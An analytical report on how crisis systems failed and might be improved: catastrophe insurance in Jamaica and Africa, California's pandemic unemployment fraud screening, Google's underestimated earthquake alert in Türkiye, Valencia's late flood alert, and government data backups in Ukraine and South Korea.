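ARC is also trying to pay sooner. Its ordinary policy pays at the end of the season, and the European Commission describes it as mainly a response after the damage has happened. ARC has designed "anticipatory" drought insurance for Malawi and Zambia, and *Anticipatory Insurance with African Risk Capacity*, published by Tufts University, sets out how to weigh the pilot's costs and benefits. Earlier payments have to be based on less of the season's rainfall, so this insurance will probably miss more droughts and pay out on more false alarms than the ordinary policy.

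Caribbean leaders called for an examination of catastrophe bonds after Beryl, but Jamaica arranged another one. In May 2026 the World Bank issued the $200 million bond, which covers four more hurricane seasons. It has 19 boxes and pressure thresholds like the last one, and no soft trigger. According to Artemis' *IBRD CAR Jamaica 2026*, a storm at 900 millibars or lower in any box could trigger payment of the full amount.

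The new terms look better for Jamaica. The modelled chance of a payment in any year has risen from 2.34% to 3.86%, and the margin has fallen from 7% to 6.75%. Jamaica pays $13.5 million a year for cover that should return nearly $5 million a year on average, a much smaller markup than before. Some of the improvement may not be real, because Moody's has replaced AIR as the modeller and the two firms may rate the same storms differently. Investor demand probably also helped. The new bond attracted 25 investors, compared with 15 in 2024, even though investors in the previous bond had just lost all their money because of Melissa.

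## Unemployment claims and fraud screening in California during the pandemic

When the pandemic closed businesses in March 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) had to make individual decisions on millions of unemployment claims. It relaxed its checks to pay people quickly, and billions of dollars probably went to fraudsters. Around the turn of 2021, it stopped payment on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor had flagged as suspicious, but more than half turned out to be legitimate.

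### How a claim normally went through

Most people file online, and EDD's computer system first tries to file the claim automatically. It compares the claimant's Social Security number and driving licence with government records and looks for signs that the person may not qualify. Claimants must have earned enough, lost their job through no fault of their own, and be able to work, available for it and looking for it. If something doesn't match, staff take over. The Legislative Analyst's Office notes in *Improving California's Unemployment Insurance Program* (2022) that this can happen when a claimant gives a middle initial but their licence shows the full middle name. Staff also interview people who resigned or were dismissed. Once EDD approves a claim, the claimant must certify every two weeks that they are still eligible.

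Staff were meant to handle only the claims that the automated system could not process, but these were the majority. In the three months before the pandemic, only about 30% of new claims went through automatically, according to the California State Auditor's *EDD’s Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021).

The Legislative Analyst's Office (2020) puts the normal load of California's Employment Development Department (EDD) at about 50,000 claims a week. This is the best guide to EDD's capacity, because its funding for staff falls when unemployment is low. EDD received an average of 400,000 claims a week from March to late July 2020, and nearly 2.4 million in April alone, 13 times as many as in April 2019. The California Policy Lab's *New Analysis* counted just under four million people on benefits for the week ending 2 May. EDD had published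 the first draft of a recession plan in January.

### Pay first, check later

On 20 March the secretary of the state's labour agency told EDD to pay claims without first determining whether claimants were able and available to work. EDD went further and suspended most of its other eligibility decisions, and the labour agency did not learn of this for several months. In April the secretary also suspended the two-weekly certifications for eight weeks, because claimants could not get through to the overloaded website. EDD's director soon advised her to end this suspension early because it had not reduced the traffic and people who posted their certifications anyway were creating more work for staff, but she kept it in place.

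These decisions probably got money to people sooner, but another was a mistake. EDD normally blocks payment when it doubts a claimant's identity. From April to August, it waived one of these blocks because it believed other safeguards would do the same job. Those safeguards stopped future payments but not payments for past weeks. One person who applied on 3 August, claiming to have been out of work since 2 February, received almost $22,000 before EDD disqualified the claim.

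The California State Auditor's *Significant Weaknesses in EDD's Approach to Fraud Prevention* (2021) found that EDD had paid about $1 billion under the waiver on almost 77,000 claims whose owners never proved who they were, and $490 million on 93,000 claims whose owners later did. About 55% of these claims therefore had a confirmed owner, but they received only a third of the money.

### The checks that were missing

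The waiver accounts for only about a tenth of the suspected fraud. EDD paid $111 billion in benefits from March to December 2020. The California State Auditor found that about $10.4 billion of that went to claimants whose identities EDD could not confirm. EDD lacked some of the checks that would have caught these claims, and ran others far too slowly.

California's Employment Development Department did not compare claims with prison records, although 35 states were doing so by 2016. It later estimated that it had paid $810 million to claimants whose details matched those of prisoners. Until September it did not look for addresses with an unusual number of claims, and one address had more than 1,700. Its software produced daily lists of suspicious claims, often more than 1,000 a day, but until late July two employees had to go through each list and stop the payments by hand. Another check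 compared claims with employers' wage records and found 840,000 people who seemed to be working while someone claimed benefits in their name. Staff processed these cases on paper and had dealt with 113,000 by the end of November.

Criminals mainly targeted a new federal scheme for the self-employed, who have no employer to confirm that they have lost their work. Federal rules required states to backdate these claims, so a successful fraudulent claim could bring in months of benefits at once.

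Estimates of the total loss vary. In January 2021 EDD said it had confirmed more than $11 billion in fraud and was investigating another $19 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) reports. By 2022 the state's estimate was about $20 billion, 94% of it from federal schemes. The Legislative Analyst's Office thinks the state's own share, $1.3 billion, could be as low as $100 million. EDD counted a claim as fraudulent if the claimant did not respond to a request to confirm their identity, but some honest people had already used up their benefits and had no reason to reply, while others had tried to send documents and given up. The auditor's $10.4 billion estimate has the same weakness because it also counts people who never answered.

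### Stopping the payments

In late September 2020, EDD made its first attempt at a crackdown on fraud by telling Bank of America to freeze 344,000 of the debit cards it used to pay benefits. Legitimate claimants could not buy food or pay bills. Within about two weeks, EDD asked the bank to unfreeze all the cards, including 73,000 it had picked out itself. The bank refused, citing its own legal duty to prevent fraud, and wanted EDD to verify each cardholder first. A consultant rated 72,000 of the accounts as low risk, but by 10 December EDD had verified only about 7,500 people. At that rate, verifying the low-risk group alone would have taken about two years.

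In December EDD hired Thomson Reuters to check nearly ten million existing claims for signs of fraud. EDD stopped payment on the flagged claims without warning, and claimants had to prove their identity through the online service ID.me. EDD initially said it had stopped 1.4 million claims, a figure that seems to include some it doubted for reasons other than identity. The Legislative Analyst's Office later put the number flagged at 1.1 million, of which 600,000 proved legitimate. Those claimants went several weeks without benefits.

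### How many flags were right?

If 600,000 of the 1.1 million flags were wrong, at most 500,000, or 45%, were right. The true share was probably lower, since some honest claimants must have failed the identity check. In its first eight weeks, ID.me turned away about 20% of the people it judged legitimate. If the same happened in January, the 600,000 who passed were four fifths of 750,000 honest claimants, and about a third of the flags were right.

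The flags may not have become more reliable, even though the sharp rise in fraud ought to have made them so. The table shows how this could happen, using invented figures for 100,000 claims and assuming that the screening always catches 80% of fraudulent ones.

| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims that look suspicious | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
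| Ordinary year | 1% | 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| More fraud, same kind of honest claimant | 10% | 1% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| More fraud, unusual honest claimants | 10% | 10% | 8,000 | 9,000 | 47% |

If fraud rose and nothing else changed, nine in ten flags would be correct. But a shock also changes honest people's claims. A self-employed hairdresser has no wage record, a household whose members all worked at one restaurant files four claims from the same address, and someone who couldn't get through to the office for months asks for a long period of back pay. Any of these might reasonably look suspicious in an ordinary year. In the last row, these honest claims cancel out the gain in accuracy, and there are nine times as many false alarms even before the number of claims rises.

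This kind of distribution shift is a likely explanation for California's false alarms, but outsiders cannot confirm it because EDD said only that the contractor used industry-standard measures of fraud. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2021) questioned what information the flags were based on. If roughly nine million of the claims reviewed were honest, the screening wrongly flagged about 7% of them. That error rate might be tolerable if a flag led only to a quick phone call, but in California it cut off the claimant's income.

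The analyst's office argues that EDD should have given people 30 days to prove their identity before it stopped paying them. This would have cost money, because EDD rarely recovers payments from impostors, whereas it repays honest claimants for missed weeks once it has confirmed their identity. At the average benefit EDD used in its estimates, $282 a week before federal supplements, another 30 days of payments on 500,000 claims would come to about $600 million. That is an upper limit on the loss to fraud, because some of those claims were honest and others were no longer drawing money. EDD could have avoided most of the loss by stopping payments on the most suspicious claims at once and warning the other claimants first, but it would have needed to know how reliable the different flags were.

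### Too few people to handle the exceptions

A shortage of staff made both errors worse. Before the pandemic, California received 50,000 claims a week, and staff handled 70% of them, or about 35,000, manually. From March to September 2020, software filed just over half of online claims automatically, helped by a new tool that applied looser rules. Even with this improvement, about 4.7 million claims needed manual work, or roughly 180,000 a week, five times as many as before the pandemic.

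EDD could not solve this quickly by hiring. Training a new agent to handle all parts of a claim took 10 to 13 months, which EDD cut to nine. The training also took experienced staff off claims to teach. EDD hired more than 2,000 such agents, then added another 2,000 or so staff with brief training, who at first could do little more than help callers reset passwords or register online. These later hires had to put 29% of the calls they answered on a list for someone else to return.

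The California State Auditor gives the following figures for the call centre in 2020.

| Month | Calls | Answered by an agent | Average hold time | Full-time equivalent agents on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.8 million | 6.7% | 10 minutes | 159 |
| April | 61.6 million | 0.45% | 21 minutes | 222 |
| June | 46.2 million | 1.1% | 35 minutes | 599 |
| August | 17.3 million | 4.5% | 33 minutes | 931 |
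| October | 3.6 million | 6.3% | 16 minutes | 1,153 |

Many of these calls were repeats from people who had not got through. At the end of April, the average caller tried at least ten times in a week. People also sent questions online, and more than 400,000 messages about mistakes on their claims piled up. In November, EDD closed them without replying, reasoning that most of the senders had probably been paid by then.

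More than 800,000 people in the regular state scheme waited over 21 days for a first payment on claims filed between April and September. The Employment Development Department's total backlog reached about 1.6 million claims, including some it had already paid but still had to review. By December it reported a backlog of 685,700 claims, of which fewer than 20,000 were unpaid because the department still had work to do on them.

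California's Employment Development Department (EDD) also fell behind on its mail. A strike team that the governor sent in July 2020 found an average of about 200 kilograms of unopened mail in each field office. During the pandemic, EDD disqualified 3.4 million claims because it had not received or processed the requested information in time. About 200,000 people appealed, and the appeals board overturned the decision in 78% of cases. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all 3.4 million was probably lower, but EDD had little basis for treating a missing reply as a sign of fraud when it had left so much mail unopened.

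More automation reduced both fraud and the load on staff after EDD adopted ID.me in October 2020. The share of new online claims that went through automatically rose from about 57% to over 90%, and EDD says the service stopped 357,000 fraudulent attempts by the end of the year. But it also turned away almost 144,000 honest claimants in eight weeks, who then had to apply on paper or by phone, on lines that hardly anyone could get through to.

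### The department's defence and its critics

Rita Saenz, who became EDD's director after the worst of the surge, told the auditor that the state had gone from record employment to record unemployment almost overnight. EDD had to set up four new federal programs, one without the usual safeguards, while domestic and foreign crime rings attacked the system. In her view, the federal government gave the states too little help. In 2010, the worst full year of the previous recession, EDD paid $22.9 billion, about a fifth of what it paid in the first ten months of the pandemic.

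EDD also had conflicting legal duties. It had to pay on time, but federal law required it to verify identities, and the US Department of Labor never waived the checks California had suspended. In December 2020 the Department of Labor ordered EDD to resume those checks and go back over the ones it had skipped. That left 12.7 million possible eligibility problems to examine, at about half an hour each. Examining half of them would take over three million hours, more than all 1,270 of EDD's pre-pandemic agents could work in a year, though an EDD manager thought fewer would need that much effort. Some claimants who had followed every instruction might have to repay benefits.

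The auditor accepts that no agency could have handled the surge smoothly, but says EDD ignored warnings. In April and May 2020 the Department of Labor told states to keep guarding against fraud, and its inspector general warned that California could lose at least $1.2 billion. In July Bank of America sent EDD a list of almost 66,000 suspicious accounts, and EDD could not show that it had answered. In 2011 the auditor had already reported slow payments and lengthy training.

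The Legislative Analyst's Office, by contrast, complains that EDD worries too much about fraud. Employers pay for the state scheme through a tax that rises when their former workers claim, so they want fewer claims. Federal overseers also press EDD to avoid errors. From 2019 to 2021, workers who appealed EDD's decisions won more than half the time, compared with less than a quarter in other states.

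The two criticisms are compatible because EDD was strict about details like middle names, which delayed honest people, but did not routinely check whether claimants were in prison or whether many claims shared an address, as 1,700 did in one case. The strike team concluded that EDD's anti-fraud measures delayed everyone without preventing fraud. EDD needed better checks rather than a stricter or looser threshold. But it could hardly have known which checks to keep, because it had never measured how accurately any of them detected fraud.

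### Reforms since the surge

EDD agreed to the auditor's recommendations, which included a single unit to coordinate fraud work and a plan for assessing its detection tools. In December 2020, it signed an agreement to receive state prison data. LAist's *Fixing California's Unemployment System* reports that lawmakers then proposed requiring checks against prison data, creating an office to advocate for claimants, and letting people correct honest mistakes before the system locked them out.

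In 2016, EDD began a project to replace its old computer system with a single new one for its benefit schemes. Unemployment insurance was due to move last, in March 2024. EDD paused the project in September 2020, on the strike team's advice, so that it could simplify its procedures before building them into new software.

The 90% automatic rate of late 2020 is a poor guide to how EDD would cope with another surge in claims, because it depended partly on looser rules that made sense only under the federal scheme for the self-employed, which has since ended. The auditor later added EDD to its list of high-risk state agencies, partly because it could no longer reliably estimate its improper payments, Courthouse News reported. EDD's director by then, Nancy Farias, objected that the pandemic had overwhelmed every state's system, according to California Insider's *California’s Employment Department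 Listed as ‘High Risk’ by State Auditor*. That is a fair defence of what happened in 2020, but EDD cannot show that its new checks work better than the old ones without a reliable estimate of improper payments.

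## Two public warnings that failed: Türkiye in 2023 and Valencia in 2024

California could repay honest claimants for the weeks they had missed, but nobody can make up for a late warning. On 6 February 2023 Google's earthquake alert system, which sends alerts without human approval, had seconds to estimate the size of a huge earthquake in south-east Türkiye. Its estimate was far too low, and hardly anyone got the loud alarm. On 29 October 2024 officials in the Spanish region of Valencia had most of a day to act and received reports of flooding for hours, but they alerted people's phones only after water had filled the streets of several towns.

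### How phones detect an earthquake

An earthquake sends out fast P-waves, which do little damage, and slower S-waves, which do most of the damage. A warning system detects the P-waves near the epicentre and alerts people farther away before the S-waves arrive.

*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025), written by a Google engineer, explains how the company does this with ordinary phones. Every Android phone has an accelerometer, the sensor used to rotate the picture when someone turns the phone sideways. If a stationary phone registers a P-wave, it sends a signal and its rough location to Google's server. A single phone may be shaking for some other reason, so the server compares signals from many phones and estimates the earthquake's location and size.

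The estimate determines which of two alerts each phone receives. "Be Aware", for light shaking, is a quiet notification. "Take Action", for stronger shaking, fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm, even on a phone set to Do Not Disturb. The first shock in Türkiye struck at 04:17, when only the loud alert would have woken people.

Google launched the system in 2021 and had extended it to 98 countries by the end of 2023. According to Stogaitis, the number of people with access to any earthquake warning has risen from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, largely because of Google's system. Türkiye had no national system.

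### Why the first shock looked small

The first shock had a magnitude of 7.8, but Google's system estimated it at between 4.5 and 4.9, according to the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. Google sent 469 loud alerts and about half a million quiet ones. Some ten million people within 158 kilometres of the epicentre could have received the loud alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety. More than 55,000 people died in this earthquake and another later that day.

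Part of the explanation is physical. A large earthquake grows as the fault tears, and here the fault tore for about 80 seconds along 350 kilometres. A system that waits for the final size will warn many people too late. This rupture also started slowly, on a smaller fault, before spreading to the main one. In *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* (2025), Marcou, Lux and colleagues replayed recordings from Turkish seismic stations through EPIC, a program used in the American west coast's warning system. Its first estimate, 4.6 seconds after the rupture began, was magnitude 5.6. The estimate peaked at 6.7 eight seconds later and never reached the actual 7.8, because EPIC uses only four seconds of data from each station and so missed the spread to the main fault.

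Some underestimate was therefore likely, but Google's was much worse than EPIC's. Another phone-based system, the Earthquake Network (EQN), also did better than Google's that night. *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning* (Finazzi, Bossu and Cotton, 2024) reports that EQN warned of strong shaking 12.8 seconds after the rupture began, using signals from only 20 phones. Finazzi has a research agreement with the company that supplied the data, but the times and distances are specific enough for others to check.

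EQN's published formula shows how much the estimated magnitude matters:

I = 1.03M − 2.15 log₁₀ r + 2.31

Here M is the estimated magnitude, r is the distance in kilometres from the underground point where the rupture starts, and I is the intensity, a measure of how strongly the ground shakes at a particular place. Google sends the loud alert at an intensity of about 5. The table gives the distance from the epicentre at which the formula predicts that intensity, for an earthquake 10 kilometres deep.

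| Magnitude | Where the figure comes from | Radius of the strong-shaking zone |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Google, low end | None |
| 4.9 | Google, high end | 7 km |
| 6.7 | EPIC's peak, in the replay | 90 km |
| 7.1 | EQN on the night, worked back from its alert radius | 141 km |
| 7.8 | Actual magnitude | 306 km |

Google's formula is probably different, but any reasonable formula would make the zone far smaller at a magnitude of 4.9, which would explain why so few phones sounded the alarm.

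EQN had the better estimate but few users. Its strong-shaking warning went to 382 people, because only those who had installed the app could receive it. Within hours, the number of Turkish users jumped from 33,000 to 225,000. This overloaded EQN's servers, and the system missed the second earthquake, of magnitude 7.5, nine hours after the first.

### No time for a person to approve

Marcou and colleagues calculate a user's warning time as the S-wave's arrival time minus the time taken to issue and deliver the alert. Human approval would add another delay. The table takes the warning times that Finazzi and colleagues calculated for EQN's alert, measured until the shaking became strong, and subtracts 30 seconds for a person to approve the alert.

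| Distance from epicentre | Warning without approval | Warning after 30 seconds for approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 km | 0–6 s | None |
| 25–50 km | 0–26 s | None |
| 50–75 km | 8–39 s | 0–9 s |
| 75–100 km | 15–50 s | 0–20 s |
| 100–125 km | 21–57 s | 0–27 s |
| 125–150 km | 30–64 s | 0–34 s |

Thirty seconds would be quick for someone who has to read a screen at four in the morning and decide whether the readings from 20 phones are right. But even with a delay that short, nobody within 50 kilometres would get any warning. The approver would probably not have corrected the error either, because they would have seen a magnitude of 4.9 and approved the quiet alert.

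People can, however, choose the alert threshold in advance. Marcou and colleagues found that, despite its low estimates, EPIC could have given some areas of strong shaking up to 20 seconds of warning if alerts had gone to everyone who could expect an intensity of 3 or 4. This would also alert many people who then feel very little, but they may not mind. In a survey Google attached to its alerts, 79% of respondents who had felt no shaking still called the alert very helpful. These respondents chose to answer, though, and they might feel differently after repeated alarms at night.

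### What testing could have caught

After the earthquake, Google's researchers changed the algorithm and simulated the first shock again. The system then generated 10 million loud alerts and 67 million quiet ones. The phones had therefore collected enough information, but the software had processed it incorrectly, a fault that people could have found and fixed beforehand.

The re-run may make the new algorithm look better than it is, because the engineers already knew the right answer. ARC's drought program in Malawi also reproduced past disasters well. Google told the BBC that every warning system has trouble tuning its algorithms for large earthquakes, which is true because there are so few to learn from. But engineers can simulate a large rupture or replay one from seismic recordings, as Marcou and colleagues did. Such a test would have had a reasonable chance of exposing an error of three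 magnitude units, even though it would not show exactly how phones on bedside tables behave.

Google also had nine hours between the two earthquakes, but its system underestimated the second one too, sending 8,158 loud alerts and just under four million quiet ones. Everyone already knew that the first earthquake had been enormous, and engineers could have lowered the threshold for loud alerts in the region before the second. Changing warning software without testing it is risky, but with damaged buildings across the region and more shocks likely, a missed warning had become far more harmful than a false alarm. Nine hours is enough time for a person assigned to the task to make that judgement.

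### Two years before Google explained

In 2023 Google said it had sent its alert to millions of people before the first shock, according to PreventionWeb's *Google alert failed to warn people of Turkey earthquake*. BBC reporters spoke to hundreds of people in three cities and found nobody who had received an alert for the first shock, though a few had received one for the second. bne IntelliNews reported that Google's product lead, Micah Berman, said he was confident the system had sent alerts, but the company offered no evidence that many people had received them. Google's later figures showed that its claim about millions was wrong.

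The company published the details in the journal *Science* in July 2025, 29 months after the earthquake. Elizabeth Reddy of the Colorado School of Mines told the BBC she was frustrated that it had taken so long. In the post announcing the paper, Stogaitis described three earthquakes in which the system had worked, but he did not mention the failure in Türkiye.

The delay matters because governments use such information to decide whether to build their own systems. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network in the United States, wondered whether some might decide not to build one because Google already had. Google says its alerts only supplement national systems, but Türkiye had none. TechSpot notes that outsiders also cannot fully check the software, because the algorithms are proprietary and the data come from private phones.

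Google has since reported good results for its Android alerts. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the system's response to a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. The system detected the earthquake in 5.3 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 99% precision, meaning almost all the alerts were justified. But this is Google's assessment of its own product, and a magnitude 6.2 earthquake ends too soon to test the weakness that mattered in 2023.

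Google wants a larger public role. In *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*, Matias and Brandt (2026) write that the company wants nobody to be surprised by a natural disaster, and that it works with official alert agencies in more than 100 countries. A free warning system is far better than none for a country without its own sensors, but a government that relies on it needs to know how it performs in simulated large earthquakes and to hear about any failure within weeks. The agencies that already work with Google are well placed to ask for both.

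### Valencia hour by hour

The storm that hit Valencia was a dana, the Spanish abbreviation for an isolated area of low pressure high in the atmosphere. Much of the danger came from the Poyo ravine, which carries water from around the inland town of Chiva, past Riba-roja, towards the towns south of the city of Valencia. It was not raining in some of those towns, so residents had little reason to expect a flood.

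Mayors have told the investigating judge which warnings reached them and when. In RTVE's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer asegura que "si el Es-Alert hubiera llegado antes* (2026), Eva Sanz, the mayor of Benetússer, says that an orange weather warning arrived at 7:45 and a red one at 10:00. The weather service may have issued them somewhat earlier. At 8:55 the regional emergency centre was already discussing heavy rain and a flooded railway line south of the city, according to recordings described in Infobae's *La jueza de la dana incorpora más audios del 29O* (2026).

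At 12:02 police in Riba-roja said over the radio that the Poyo ravine was full from side to side, though it had not rained there for more than an hour. At 13:07 they reported that it had completely overflowed and trapped people in two vehicles. About 15 minutes later, witnesses thought the level might have dropped slightly. Infobae's *La jueza de la dana une a la causa comunicaciones de Policía* (2026) details these exchanges.

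At about noon the emergency centre told the towns to keep people away from rivers and ravines. Massanassa's mayor, Francisco Comes, testified that a hydrological alert reached the town at 12:20, according to Infobae's *El alcalde de Massanassa dice a la jueza de dana* (2026). The council closed the streets beside the ravine and made a loudspeaker announcement at 14:00. But around midday Carlos Mazón, the regional president, told the press that the storm was moving off towards the hills of Cuenca. Marco's *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana* (2026) reports that the mayor of Catarroja later said this had suggested the worst was passing.

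At 15:25 the emergency centre described the situation around Utiel and Requena, farther inland, as desperate. A rescue helicopter could not take off because of what staff called a super storm over Buñol, close to Chiva.

The flood swept through Massanassa from 18:30 and reached two metres in some streets. At about 18:40 Laura Sáez, the mayor of Carlet, told residents to shelter on upper floors, as Marco reports in *Una alcaldesa del PP presume ante la jueza de haber alertado* (2026). Water reached Benetússer at 19:31. Sanz, the town's mayor, asked her staff at about 19:50 to tell people to stay at home, but the phone lines had failed and the message never went out, according to Europa Press's *La alcaldesa de Benetússer afirma a la jueza de la dana* (2026).

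The regional government's alert reached phones at 20:11. By then Sanz's street was under a metre and a half of water, and all of Massanassa had flooded. The flood killed 11 people in Benetússer, most of them in garages, and 12 in Massanassa. By December 2026 the death toll for the province was 234.

The mayors have their own conduct to defend. Benetússer's emergency plan covered flooding from the river Turia but not from the Poyo ravine, and the council had not yet published it. Sanz also belongs to a party opposed to Mazón's. But the mayor of Alfafar, who belongs to Mazón's party, told the judge too that he had received insufficient information and that the emergency service should have called him.

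### Who could send the alert

ES-Alert, the Spanish system for sending a message to every phone in an area, needed a human decision. The judge, Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, says Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister for justice and the interior, was legally in charge of the emergency. Pradas chaired the coordination committee, known as Cecopi, and authorised the message, according to La Nueva España's *La jueza de la dana cree que la "tesis exculpatoria" de Mazón* (2026). The judge is examining, among other things, what time the committee convened that afternoon.

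The committee spent part of the time deciding what the message should say. Infobae's *Dos años después de la DANA, la Justicia aún busca respuestas* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the court obtained a discarded first draft, which ordered people to stay indoors. While officials were debating such measures, Mazón's chief of staff, José Manuel Cuenca, wrote to Pradas that there should be no confinement. Cuenca maintains that his comments were not binding orders. The final text only advised people to avoid travelling and did not tell them to go upstairs or stay out of garages.

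The judge believes that absurd legal arguments about confinement, and other arguments about wording, delayed the alert. She also finds it incomprehensible that officials did not warn the public earlier by other means. The investigation is unfinished, and no trial court has tested her views.

Pradas, her deputy Emilio Argüeso and the regional government say that national bodies did not give them the information they needed. The recordings weaken this defence because they show that the region's own emergency centre knew by mid-afternoon that the storm was overwhelming rescuers inland. But the messages about the Poyo ravine come from a local police force's internal radio, so they do not prove that the committee knew the ravine had overflowed.

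Mazón's lawyer argues that any delay attributable to Mazón could only have begun at 20:00, and that it did not cause the deaths. He reviewed 42 of the deaths and concluded that in most cases the message would have made no difference, because it did not tell people to go upstairs. The judge replied that this argument incriminates Pradas, who was responsible for the message. The lawyer may well be right that sending the same text eleven minutes earlier would have saved few people, but that does not show what a better text could have done at 17:00 or 18:00.

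### The inquiry at the end of 2026

Pradas and Argüeso are under investigation for causing deaths and injuries through negligence. No court has decided whether either is guilty. Europa Press' *Proceso judicial de la dana* (2026) counts 690 people heard by late October and gives 30 April 2027 as the new deadline for the investigation, which the judge can extend again.

In October 2026 the judge wrote that there were clear indications that deaths in La Torre, on the southern edge of the city, could have been avoided, as Europa Press' *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios" de que las muertes* (2026) reports. To hold anyone criminally responsible, the court has to establish what caused each death. Until it does, nobody can say reliably how many of the 234 had already died when the alert went out, or how many an earlier alert would have saved.

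The judge also asked the regional high court to investigate Mazón, but it refused in March and again in April 2026. The high court saw no solid evidence that he took a direct part in deciding to send the alert, and held that his office did not by itself make him criminally responsible for people's safety. La Nueva España's *La estrategia de Mazón* (2026) reports that Mazón believes the judge is still investigating him, which she denies. Cuenca deleted his WhatsApp messages from that day, and American authorities have told the judge that the company does not keep their content.

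### Would a river trigger have warned people in time?

An automatic trigger could have sent the alert without waiting for the committee, much as the Dutch storm surge barrier closes without anyone's approval. The table compares possible triggers with when the flood reached two of the towns.

| Signal | Time | Before the flood in Massanassa (18:30) | Before the flood in Benetússer (19:31) |
|---|---|---|---|
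| Red weather warning reaches Benetússer | 10:00 | 8 h 30 min | 9 h 31 min |
| Ravine full at Riba-roja | 12:02 | 6 h 28 min | 7 h 29 min |
| Hydrological alert reaches Massanassa | 12:20 | 6 h 10 min | 7 h 11 min |
| Ravine overflows at Riba-roja | 13:07 | 5 h 23 min | 6 h 24 min |
| Flood reaches Massanassa | 18:30 | – | 1 h 1 min |
| Actual phone alert | 20:11 | 1 h 41 min late | 40 min late |

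Any of these triggers would have led to a warning sooner than the committee did. Even a trigger based on water reaching the streets of Massanassa would have given people in Benetússer an hour's warning, enough time to leave the garages and climb the stairs.

The earlier triggers have a drawback, because the water that filled the ravine at noon did not flood either town. People who received an alert at 13:07 and went upstairs would have seen dry streets all afternoon, and by six o'clock many would have concluded that it was a false alarm. Some might have gone down to move their cars just as the flood arrived. A system that cancelled the alert when the water dropped could have made this worse, by leading people to believe they were safe while the flood was still coming. The system would have needed to keep the warning in force while the storm was still over the hills upstream.

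The number of false alarms such a trigger would cause depends on how often the ravine fills without flooding the towns. A rough calculation with invented figures shows how many might be acceptable. Suppose an alert reaches 200,000 people and each of them loses two hours, or 400,000 hours in total. In a real flood, suppose it saves 100 people who would each live another 40 years. That is about 35 million hours of life, enough to outweigh nearly 90 false alarms. If the alert saved only ten people, the hours gained would still outweigh almost nine false alarms.

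The lost hours probably matter less than the risk that people may ignore the alert after a few false alarms. If half of them ignore it on the night of the flood, it might save only half as many lives. This risk is a good reason to require two signals, such as a full ravine and heavy rain upstream, before phones sound, but it does not justify leaving the whole decision to a committee that has not yet agreed on the wording.

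Officials could also have settled the wording in advance. The argument over confinement arose because an order to stay indoors restricts people's freedom, so someone has to be sure the law allows it. Advice to go upstairs and keep out of garages doesn't raise that question. An official could have written it beforehand, with no need for AI to draft it during the emergency, and a river gauge reading could have triggered it while the committee was still discussing whether to order anything more. Sáez gave her residents much the same advice an hour and a half before the regional alert.

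## Losing the systems altogether: Ukraine in 2022 and South Korea in 2025

Valencia's alert system worked once someone used it, but a government can also lose its computers. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine prepared for this by copying official records to data centres abroad. South Korea was much less prepared on 26 September 2025, when a battery fire in one building stopped 709 government systems, some of which took three months to restore.

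### Copying Ukraine's registers abroad

A state register is an official record, such as of who owns a house or who has paid tax. Before the invasion, Ukrainian law required certain state data to stay on servers inside the country, according to Babel's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies*. Such a rule keeps records under the control of local officials and away from foreign courts, but in a war it also leaves every copy within range of the same missiles.

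A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament passed a law that let government data move to the cloud, meaning computers that a company runs and rents out over the internet. But the law firm Baker McKenzie noticed that, between readings of the bill, lawmakers had added a sentence banning the processing of legally protected personal data in data centres outside Ukraine. The firm believed the authorities had not intended such a broad ban. Many registers consist largely of personal data, so an official sending one abroad might have had to rely on that interpretation.

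On the day of the invasion, staff from Amazon's cloud business met Ukrainian officials to discuss bringing in Snowballs, which are rugged, suitcase-sized storage devices. A set reached Kraków in Poland within two days, according to Amazon's *Safeguarding Ukraine's data to preserve its present and build its future*. Officials could copy records onto the devices and send them out of the country even if the network was slow or under attack.

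Amazon later put the total at more than 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes. That covers much more than state registers, as Ukrinform's *Amazon helps Ukraine move 10 petabytes of data to cloud* lists 27 ministries, 18 universities, a large online school and dozens of private companies. But dev.ua's *Foreign providers have provided state registries with access to the cloud* reports that Ukraine's digital ministry gave the same number for the storage space available for backups of registers.

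The first devices could have carried only a small part of the total. TechRadar's *Ukraine hails "priceless" help from Amazon Web Services* reports three Snowballs, and Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022) gives each a capacity of 80 terabytes. Together they could hold 240 terabytes, just over 2% of the total, so the rest must have travelled over networks or on later trips.

Mykhailo Fedorov, the digital minister, said at an Amazon conference that the company's leaders "made a decision that saved the Ukrainian government and economy". Some of this was probably courtesy, but the word "decision" also shows a weakness in the plan, which depended on a foreign company that could have refused.

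The backup arrangement for Diia, the government's app for official documents and services, is a better guide to whether public services could resume quickly than the volume of data moved. According to dev.ua, Diia copies its applications as well as its data to Amazon every day. If it lost its servers in Ukraine, staff could in principle restart the service abroad with about a day's changes missing. Daily copying is less help against an intruder who deletes or alters records, because the next copy will contain the same damage unless someone keeps older versions.

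### The fire in Daejeon

South Korea's National Information Resources Service runs data centres for government ministries. 국가인공지능전략위원회's *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a report by the country's national AI strategy committee, traces the history of the Daejeon centre. When it opened in 2005, its backup batteries had their own room in the basement. From 2012 the service put batteries in the server rooms. After a fire at a private data centre in 2022, the service decided to separate the batteries from the servers again, and the 2025 fire started while workers were moving them.

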